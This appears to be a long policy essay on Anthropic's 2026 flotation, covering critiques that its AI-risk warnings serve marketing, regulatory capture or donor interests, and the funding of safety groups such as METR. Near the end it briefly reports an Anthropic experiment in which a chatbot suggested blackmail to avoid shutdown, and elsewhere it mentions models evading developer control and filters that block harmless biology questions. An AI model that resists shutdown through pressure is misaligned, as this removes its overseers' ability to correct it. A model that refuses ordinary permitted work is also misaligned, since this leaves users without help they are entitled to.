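On 19 November Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the largest flotation on record. Investors may have bought because of its warnings about AI risk, despite them, or without considering them. It is impossible to tell which from the amount raised, because there was no otherwise identical company selling the same models without the warnings.

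### What the warnings have cost

Only some of the damage Anthropic has suffered in its dealings with the American government was related to safety, so those dealings are a weaker test than they seem of whether it keeps up its warnings when they hurt the company.

Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters story about the prospectus, lists the main episodes. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of Defense designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. In June the Department of Commerce restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to all countries, and the company switched them off for all customers until the department relented.

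The February measures did follow from a position Anthropic had taken. The blog post *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns* recounts that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes", and that Anthropic refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said at the time that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values. The dispute shows that Anthropic will risk a serious fight over a principle, but it was about how a government might abuse the technology, and the company was not being punished for talking about extinction.

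Reuters gives no reason for the June export restrictions, so its account is not evidence that they were a sacrifice made for safety. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covers the whole industry, so it is not evidence about Anthropic in particular.

The direct losses may also have been modest, since government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. The larger threat was to its other business, and the company warned investors that it might suffer "material revenue losses" and that customers and partners might think worse of it.

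In his reply to Calvin, Amodei gives a longer list of costly decisions. Besides the Mythos delay and the February dispute, he mentions filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. These block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own looser rules. He also says that Anthropic was the first frontier company to stop selling to Chinese-controlled firms, including those that operate through other countries, and as far as he knows is still the only one. The filters and the sales ban are persuasive examples because they send paying customers elsewhere. His support for limits on chip exports to China is less persuasive because, although it has annoyed partners on whom Anthropic depends, it also holds back Chinese competitors.

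Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on the list came at substantial cost, although he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei gives no cost figures for any of them and concedes that someone could find an ulterior motive for each.

AI companies' warnings can also be used against them in court. On 12 November, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the risk of losing control of AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*, the plaintiffs quote leading figures from all five companies acknowledging severe threats.

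### The MisAnthropic Statement

A better version of the advertising charge is that a company advertises its own responsibility. This charge can hold even if the company's fears are sincere. The commentator Liron Shapira made it in a debate described in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees are worried, but he said that by building AI anyway they make it look acceptable for anyone to build it. Albergotti also judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it".

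The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement, published a similar accusation, the MisAnthropic Statement, on 18 November 2026, the day before the flotation. Its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They said it is trying to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite its own warnings that people could lose control of such systems and that power could end up in few hands. They also accused it of using its safety image to attract investors, employees and the public while it weakened its commitments and lobbied for rules that suited it.

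The National counted at least 80 signatories at the start, and the organisers later claimed more than 1,000. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart (economics) and Sheldon Glashow (physics), and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Some signatories want AI development to slow down, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Others, including Guillaume Verdon and George Hotz, want it to go faster.

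Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) looked at what some of the letter's signatories stand to gain. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic. Mary Rasenberger leads the Authors Guild, which is in disputes over the use of books to train models. Babuschkin's signature therefore adds little weight to the letter, but no single interest could explain a list that includes both Soares and Verdon. Most signatories only signed the text, and each may have had a different complaint in mind. The letter does not name its author. Nathan Lambert, a critic of Anthropic, told Gizmodo he found the letter too strong to sign.

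The best-documented part of the accusation concerns Anthropic's promise, in a 2023 policy, not to train or release models above certain levels of risk until it had the required protections, even if that meant pausing while its competitors continued. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker promise to consider delaying development if it was in the lead and judged that continuing would materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. It also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

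Anthropic's reason was that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. That may well be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when the promise helped build the company's reputation. Anyone who joined or invested because Anthropic had committed to stopping had lost that assurance by the time of the flotation. But Anthropic made both the change and its reasons public, so deception is a poor description. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, told Time that the change was not a reversal.

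Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had said at the time that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. The November signatories thought the veneer was still in place and working. It is hard to tell who is right, because nobody can easily separate the customers and recruits who came for the safety record from those who came for a good model. Anthropic stresses its safety record when courting business customers, so it evidently thinks the record helps.

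Exame found the history of the lobbying more complicated than the accusation, because Anthropic was hesitant about one Californian bill and openly supported another.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Amodei had addressed many of the same points in his exchange with Calvin a few weeks earlier. He defended the February change as necessary flexibility, described the company's huge computing contracts as ordinary business, and accepted that it could have handled some episodes better, including the letter to Congress. His main argument was that a company can raise the industry's standards only if it is at the frontier. Mowshowitz interpreted the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Amodei's second essay, which reported a training delay, suggests that Anthropic is a little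 more willing to slow down on its own, although outsiders have only the company's explanation for the delay.

### Does extinction crowd out other harms?

Khlaaf's objection to Anthropic is also a version of the distraction charge. She says that since its first safety policy, the company has concentrated on possible catastrophes and neglected existing harms. People have used Claude to commit fraud and create malware, and cybersecurity researchers say that someone used it to steal data from the Mexican government. A company can neglect one kind of harm while it studies another, but the wider claim, that talk of extinction draws public attention and money away from present harms, needs evidence about the public and donors.

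The claim assumes that the two subjects compete. Attention is limited, but a newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one unrelated to AI. Readers who start to worry about AI for one reason may also become more receptive to other reasons.

The months after the May 2023 extinction statement offer a rough test of the accusation. At the end of October, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight discrimination by AI systems, called it "quite comprehensive". The international summit Britain hosted in November fits the accusation better, because three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed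 to handle the other harms.

Donors kept funding organisations that work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its grants to the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

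Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of these grants may have been under consideration before the extinction statement appeared. They might also have been larger without the statement. ChatGPT's success raised interest in AI of every kind that year, which could have hidden a real diversion. But a diversion as severe as critics predicted in the summer of 2023 should have shown up in these budgets.

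## Are the warnings a way to obtain rules that shut out competitors?

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. In September 2026, days after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the economist George Stigler had answered this question 50 years earlier. He argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that regulation is, "as a rule", something an industry acquires. One reason is that a rule worth millions to a few companies may cost each voter only a few cents, so only the companies lobby.

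Such rules can have sincere supporters as well as self-interested ones. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "Bootleggers and Baptists", after laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because legal shops had to close. In AI, researchers who fear extinction would be the Baptists and frontier developers would be the bootleggers, though one person could be both. The theory can hold even if nobody lies, so showing that Amodei is sincere doesn't refute it.

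### How a safety rule can protect a large company

Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $20 million a year on tests, audits and reports. The table shows what this would cost three invented companies, first if the law covers everyone and then if it exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Share of revenue if the law covers everyone | Share of revenue with the exemption |
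|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Medium | $1 billion | 2% | 2% |
| Start-up | $40 million | 50% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the start-up probably closes. If competition from it would have cost the large developer $30 million a year in profit, the large developer spends $20 million on compliance and comes out $10 million ahead. With the exemption, the start-up survives and the large developer gains nothing from the $20 million it spends. The strength of the accusation therefore depends heavily on the size threshold in a bill. The medium-sized company can complain in either case, because it spends 20 times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as the large developer does.

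A licence can be worse for newcomers than a duty to report. A newcomer earns nothing while it waits for permission, but an established company can keep selling its older models. If a rule let regulators order a model's withdrawal, open-weight developers could not comply, because they lose control of a model once they release it. If such a rule stopped a large company from releasing open-weight models, it would also hurt start-ups that build products on those models, even if the start-ups themselves were exempt.

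Economists and lawyers disagree about how likely regulatory capture is in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the firms they regulate. All three conditions hold for frontier AI. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that in recent decades the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, and has more often exploited existing rules. This finding is somewhat more credible because the paper opposes a central AI regulator, and evidence of such lobbying would have supported its argument. The paper identifies a larger risk that lawyers, doctors, teachers and other professions would press a regulator to protect them from AI.

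### The charge and Anthropic's reply

The accusation appeared in a draft Trump executive order in late 2025. According to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, the leaked draft blamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for state laws such as California's SB 53. It called SB 53 complex and burdensome, and the catastrophic risk behind it purely speculative. It also gave David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, a role in starting work on a federal standard that would override conflicting state laws.

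Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, made a more detailed case in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argued that only wealthy companies could afford independent testing, and that a ten-person start-up could not keep up with complex compliance rules. He added that restrictions on open models would push business customers towards paying for models from companies like Anthropic. Wilcox (2026), writing in The Blaze after Anthropic went public, called open-weight AI the company's "worst nightmare", arguing that its business depends on keeping models closed and expensive.

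Amodei answered this criticism in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. As evidence, he cited the size exemptions in two California bills and his support for stricter government tests for frontier models than for weaker ones. He also rejected the assumption that regulation concentrates power. He argued that AI would concentrate power anyway, because the best models need so much computing power, and that fair institutions could limit how the leading companies use their power.

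His reply is strongest on small companies. It is weaker on open-weight models, because he also supports testing those models once they approach the frontier. An open-weight developer would be exempt from the strictest tests while its models were well behind the frontier, but would face them just as its model became a serious alternative to Claude.

### California and New York

California's SB 1047, which failed in 2024, is the hardest of the state bills for critics to describe as a barrier against small companies. It exempted developers below a size threshold. By Amodei's account, Anthropic was "ambivalent" about the bill and objected that the threshold was too low. A company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would have welcomed a low threshold. Amodei is describing his own company, but his account is consistent with Exame's account of its lobbying.

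Anthropic supported SB 53, which became law in 2025. Amodei gives its threshold as $500 million, so the ten-person start-up in Miller's example would have nothing to file. In his reply to Nathan Calvin, Amodei added that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of the bill when AI regulation was very unpopular, and that others had weakened it.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 resemble SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, all three call for safety plans, public reports on models, reports of safety incidents and whistleblower protection. Their main obligations fall on what the laws call large frontier developers. These rules would do little to keep a small company out of the market.

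These laws could still help one large company against another. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. Anthropic already published safety policies and long reports on its models, so a law requiring such documents would cost it little. A large competitor that had never produced them would have to spend more. That advantage is real but probably small for companies of this size. It is also hard to see how any legislature could require good practice without favouring the companies that already follow it.

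Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that in May 2025 Anthropic was urging members of Congress to vote against a federal bill that would override state AI regulation, and that this lobbying angered White House officials. The state frontier safety laws mostly don't cover small developers, which weakens the reply an accuser might make, that large companies cope better than small ones with 50 sets of rules.

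### Anthropic's own framework

In June 2026 Anthropic described in detail the rules it wanted. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) immediately predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, proposed obligations only for developers that both train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator. Fines would rise with a company's global revenue.

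Miller wrote his article six weeks later, so the proposal he was attacking already excluded his start-up. The spending condition would apply to a well-funded newcomer with no revenue yet, but a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can probably afford to write reports.

Outside evaluation could become expensive. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or 40% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. A developer that size would presumably need a much smaller contract, since it would have fewer models and staff to examine. But if regulators treated Anthropic's arrangement as the standard, medium-sized companies would struggle to afford it. Anthropic's framework suggests paying evaluators from government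 money or a common industry fund, which could reduce the problem if the larger companies paid most of it.

Two other parts of the framework give the accusation more support. Anthropic expects dangerous models to become cheaper to train, and says it may eventually make sense to set a threshold based on what a model can do. Depending on how Congress wrote it, such a threshold could cover the small developers that the present one exempts, and Amodei's defence rests mainly on that exemption. There is a good safety reason for the change, since a cheap model that can help someone make a biological weapon is as dangerous as an expensive one.

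The framework also calls for channels through which large developers could report "distillation attacks" to the government and to each other. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which lets a competitor copy some of its abilities cheaply. Measures against distillation would directly protect companies whose models are worth copying. Amodei told Calvin that distillation is not a major commercial threat to Anthropic and that his concern is national security. Even if that is true, the measures would clearly benefit Anthropic.

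Amodei has also said he supports a proposal from Demis Hassabis for a body like FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by them. If frontier developers funded an AI regulator this way, they could have more influence over it than over a government department. Who wrote the rules and who sat on the board would then matter more than the size of the companies covered.

### Capture through weaker rules

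Companies can also use their influence to get less regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines regulatory capture broadly as the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". On that definition, a company that persuades Congress to pass a weak law has captured regulation as much as one that obtains a licence its rivals can't afford.

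Much of the industry's lobbying has aimed at pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a technology trade association's campaign for a single national standard and against individual state bills. The campaign has often failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the association had asked him to veto.

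OpenAI also asked for pre-emption in the policy framework it published in June 2026. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI had specified pre-emption far more fully than the definitions, measurement methods and assessors that its safety rules would need. If Congress enacted pre-emption first, states would lose their powers before the federal system worked.

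On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers a draft federal bill, which surprised many of the company's allies. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it could foresee an imminent disaster that would cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

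The draft would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). One critic estimated that it would replace almost all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reported that harms such as AI-powered fraud would not be grounds for blocking a model. It also reported that Anthropic had spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

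Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collected reactions from people who mostly share Anthropic's stated fears. Calvin said the draft would probably make it harder for a court to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. In its June framework, Anthropic had opposed overriding state law unless Congress adopted rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, thought the draft was weaker than that framework, and in places weaker than existing state law, so by Anthropic's own standard it should not have overridden any state law.

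Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said that no other frontier developer had offered as much. In July, he had called a House draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping pre-emption of state law would make it do more harm than good (*Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock 2026). He now considered Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House had introduced that month. Anthropic's draft gave regulators almost no power to write new rules and a weaker emergency power to stop a model. It also didn't require evaluators to hold a government licence, so they might compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

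This draft is hard to read as an attempt to shut out small competitors. A weak duty on large developers doesn't create much of a barrier for anyone else, and open-weight developers would probably prefer a high bar for blocking models. The main beneficiaries would be the largest companies, including Anthropic. States would lose power, and the public would bear whatever risk the weaker rules left in place. The draft is better evidence than any of the state bills for the MisAnthropic Statement's accusation that Anthropic lobbies for rules that suit it.

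But Anthropic may also have feared the administration that would enforce the law, since Washington had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock thought that even someone who took safety seriously might limit the emergency powers for fear that a president would use them against a company he disliked. The journalist Kelsey Piper was less sympathetic, concluding that Anthropic was terrified of giving the executive branch a flexible power to stop it. Such a fear would explain the high bar for blocking models, but not why the draft also took powers away from the states.

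Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft was an early text for discussion and did not include everything the company wanted. He said the damage threshold came from existing Californian law, and that some members of Congress would not support a bill that left states entirely free. He promised to narrow the pre-emption clause and pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a model's use inside the company, which Mowshowitz accepted was a big improvement. But Mowshowitz noted that an incident like the attack on Hugging Face would not have come near the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

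### An agreement to slow down

Amodei's September essay raises a separate competition problem, because he wants the leading companies to coordinate. His plan has three steps. The first is to put outside evaluators inside every frontier company. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, with a waiver from antitrust law, which stops competitors from working together against their customers. The third is to seek an agreement with China.

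AI companies would need an antitrust waiver to pause together. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering its justification. A company that pauses on its own avoids this risk but may fall behind a competitor. The features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a prosecutor prove that an illegal agreement existed. Safety might not be an adequate defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected a professional society's argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding to protect the public.

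*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an earlier request from Anthropic for official guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. Such a request is weak evidence of motive, because honest companies and a cartel would both need that permission.

The terms of an agreement would be more informative, especially whether the limit applied to companies behind the leaders. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another and both are improving at the same speed. If only the leader slows to half speed, the follower catches up in a year. If both slow to half speed, the follower needs a year to reach the leader's current position, so the lead doubles to twelve months.

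Amodei says Anthropic would prefer the version that restrains the very best models and leaves everyone else, including open-weight developers, free to catch up. Anthropic would then lose its lead. A challenger could match the leaders but might not be allowed to overtake them, so even this version would offer the leaders some protection. The leaders might also save money on training while they continued to sell their existing models.

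The American Conservative concludes that pacing would create a cartel, and quotes Amodei's statement that the most effective method is "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies". Felstead thinks such a law would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. The economic problem would remain, because a government can enforce a limit on competition more reliably than the companies could themselves. Under Stigler's theory, that gives the companies a reason to want such a law.

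Some of Amodei's accompanying proposals more clearly favour American companies. The New Indian Express notes that he wants the United States to slow down and also widen its lead over China, through chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. These measures may have security value, but they also hold back foreign competitors while Anthropic keeps its access to chips.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, and he agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he doesn't think an industry should regulate itself under those conditions. This is a good reason to have a legislature or an independent agency set the pace, but not a reason to think the pace should be faster.

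SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their main burdens on the largest developers, so the charge of shutting out competitors fits them badly. It fits better with chip controls, measures against distillation, and any slowdown that binds companies trying to catch up. It could also fit a future capability threshold, depending on how expensive compliance became. The 2026 draft bill is an example of the opposite problem, a large company asking for rules that are too weak.

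A proposed change to the FRONTIER Act may soon provide another test of companies' motives. On 19 November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published a summary of a revised version that would set minimum federal rules and let stricter state laws stand. A company that sincerely wanted strong rules, and had accepted pre-emption of state laws only to win votes, should find it easy to support that change.

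## Who funds work on AI risk, and does the money shape the findings?

Most groups that study AI risk have little to sell, so they rely on donors. Much of the money has come from a few wealthy people, two of whom also invested early in Anthropic, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* points out. They are Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee who gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some critics think these donors' money has led groups to exaggerate the danger of AI, while others think it has led them to go easy on Anthropic.

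### How much money there is

Estimates of the total differ because people count different things. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture, has spent years mapping the groups that work on AI risk. She found that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). The donors include Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose giving ended when FTX collapsed in 2022. The Philadelphia Inquirer's lower figure, hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade, covers only money aimed at elite institutions. Technical research on AI safety could account for much of the difference.

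Weiss-Blatt considers Moskovitz's organisation, Coefficient Giving, "by far" the largest donor. Its grants can grow quickly. The *Support us* page of Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks trends in AI, lists $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026.

The table adds figures from METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) and *Updates*. The amount for journalism comes from Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, and the amount for online videos comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer.

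| Recipient | Amount | Period | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work on existential risk from AI | More than $1 billion | Up to late 2025 | Weiss-Blatt's estimate for a small circle of donors |
| Epoch AI | At least $34.6 million | March 2025 to October 2026 | Grants from Coefficient Giving |
| METR | About $17 million | October 2024 | METR's share of $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND |
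| METR | About $71 million | Six months to August 2026 | Commitments from all donors |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $3.7 million | Up to September 2026 | Two grants from Coefficient Giving |
| Makers of online videos | $100,000 a month | From 2025 | Spending planned by the Future of Life Institute |

Adding the rows together would count some money twice. The METR figure for 2026 consists of commitments, which donors may pay over several years. Protos doubled it to get $142 million a year, which assumes that METR will raise as much every six months.

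Governments pay for some of this work too. METR receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute and earns a little by advising the European AI Office. Company spending could soon be larger than either government or charitable money, since Anthropic has promised Accenture $1 billion over five years, which is close to Weiss-Blatt's total for all the donors.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

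In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. Roytburg reports that Sacks cited polls in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Sacks attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

The polls are weak evidence that donors influenced American opinion, because China and the United States differ in so many other ways. Bass (2026), a Substack author who makes a related accusation, attributes Chinese optimism to tight control of messages about AI. If he is right, we can't use the Chinese figure to infer what Americans would think if the donors had given no money.

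Americans also seem to worry about different things from the donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes sympathetically about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found in its own research that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. As marketers, the group's members have some reason to report that the public needs more persuading. But if donors' money had created a national panic about extinction, the public would probably have ranked that risk higher.

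Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) told Roytburg that much of its work supports scientific and technological progress, and that it funds "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks. This answers the charge that it is hostile to technology, but not the complaint that so much of the money comes from one source.

Weiss-Blatt's map includes hundreds of university laboratories, non-profits and blogs, and she concludes that the movement is "top down" and not grassroots. Adelstein thinks the reality is "more fragmented and less sinister". They could both be partly right, since groups can share a donor without coordinating. The map is a good reason not to treat warnings from a hundred funded groups as independent opinions, but it can't show whether the donors chose people who already agreed or changed what people said.

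Donors have also gained a presence in Washington as people move from the programmes they fund into government, a route The Philadelphia Inquirer described. Someone who briefs a senator or helps to draft a bill can affect policy more than someone who publishes a paper, so the public has a strong claim to know who paid for their training or salary. To show that the donors profited, though, a critic would need an example of advice that favoured them, such as a funded adviser pressing for an exemption that helped Anthropic.

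### Paying for news and videos

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supports reporting on AI. Bass says the "AI Doom" articles it has backed, as he calls them, appeared in outlets including *The Verge*, *Science*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *TIME*. According to Protos, Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025 but says it doesn't let donors control its reporting.

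Even if Tarbell enforces that rule perfectly, its donors still affect the news, because a newspaper with an extra AI reporter will probably publish more about AI. To check whether that reporter's stories are also more alarming, someone could compare them with stories other reporters at the same outlet wrote about the same events. Bass's post includes no such comparison.

Advocates have also started to pay people who already have large audiences. ControlAI, a British campaign group, received just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, one paid collaboration with another channel brought it 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* brought 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, requires creators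 to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society, which can include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

Hank Green, *SciShow*'s best-known presenter, accepted ControlAI's sponsorship without adopting its opinion. He said that he takes all points of view seriously but leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI was paying to reach his audience, so asking only whether money changes a speaker's mind can overlook what a sponsor gains.

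Creators have a reason to exaggerate even when nobody sponsors them. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, published one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

### Does METR depend on Anthropic's share price?

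The most detailed accusation against a funded group concerns METR, the non-profit that Amodei named as a suitable outside evaluator. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, whose director, Paul Christiano, was a former OpenAI researcher. Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, led the team and still runs METR, which became independent in 2023.

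On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, Bass published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He argued that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and funds the organisations that fund METR, so METR can't risk damaging Anthropic. He added that the same money pays Tarbell to spread alarm about AI, increasing demand for evaluators. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation. He also presented Jacob Coxon as a product of this system, although Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic before any of his equity vested.

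Bass is right that the shares exist. Protos cites Forbes, which reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025. Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million that November and later put it at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth $7.7 billion. Bass says the stake is worth "more than" that amount, but by Forbes's estimate it was worth at most that much at the May valuation.

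Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. That largely rebuts the claim that he wants to enrich himself. But the foundation can give away more when Anthropic's value rises, so its grantees could still benefit.

Bass also claims that Anthropic stock makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and doesn't mention Anthropic by name. If the foundation held the largest possible stake, 0.8%, on top of those assets, Anthropic stock would have been about 43% of the total at the May valuation. When Anthropic went public in November at about $1.5 trillion, that stake would have been worth $12 billion, or about 54% of the total. These figures are rough because the foundation's other investments will have changed since the filing, and the sale of new shares may have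 reduced its percentage. Even so, a foundation with about $10 billion in other assets wouldn't go under if Anthropic failed, although Bass says many of METR's funders would.

There is much less evidence that this money reaches METR. METR lists many of its supporters, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on the list, but the list is incomplete. It ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds whose donors METR doesn't name. Open Philanthropy also appears to have recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center in 2022, when METR was still a team there. Some of Moskovitz's money may well have helped METR at some point, but that wouldn't make METR financially dependent on his Anthropic shares.

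Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. This is a narrow defence, because Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna regardless of who holds the shares. One commenter replied that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario. The marriage is a good reason to scrutinise Coefficient Giving's decisions about Anthropic, but it matters for METR only to the extent that Coefficient Giving funds METR.

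METR may have a more direct connection, which Bass doesn't mention in the post. METR lists funding recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the main channel for Tallinn's grants, and Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. METR doesn't say how much it received. If the money was a large share of its income and Tallinn still holds his stake, METR would have a conflict of interest similar to the one Bass described.

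The available evidence contradicts the claim about the payroll. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. According to its *Featured Research*, it also takes no payment for risk assessments. The rule about employees has become more important since Anthropic went public, because many of Anthropic's employees own shares they will eventually be able to sell.

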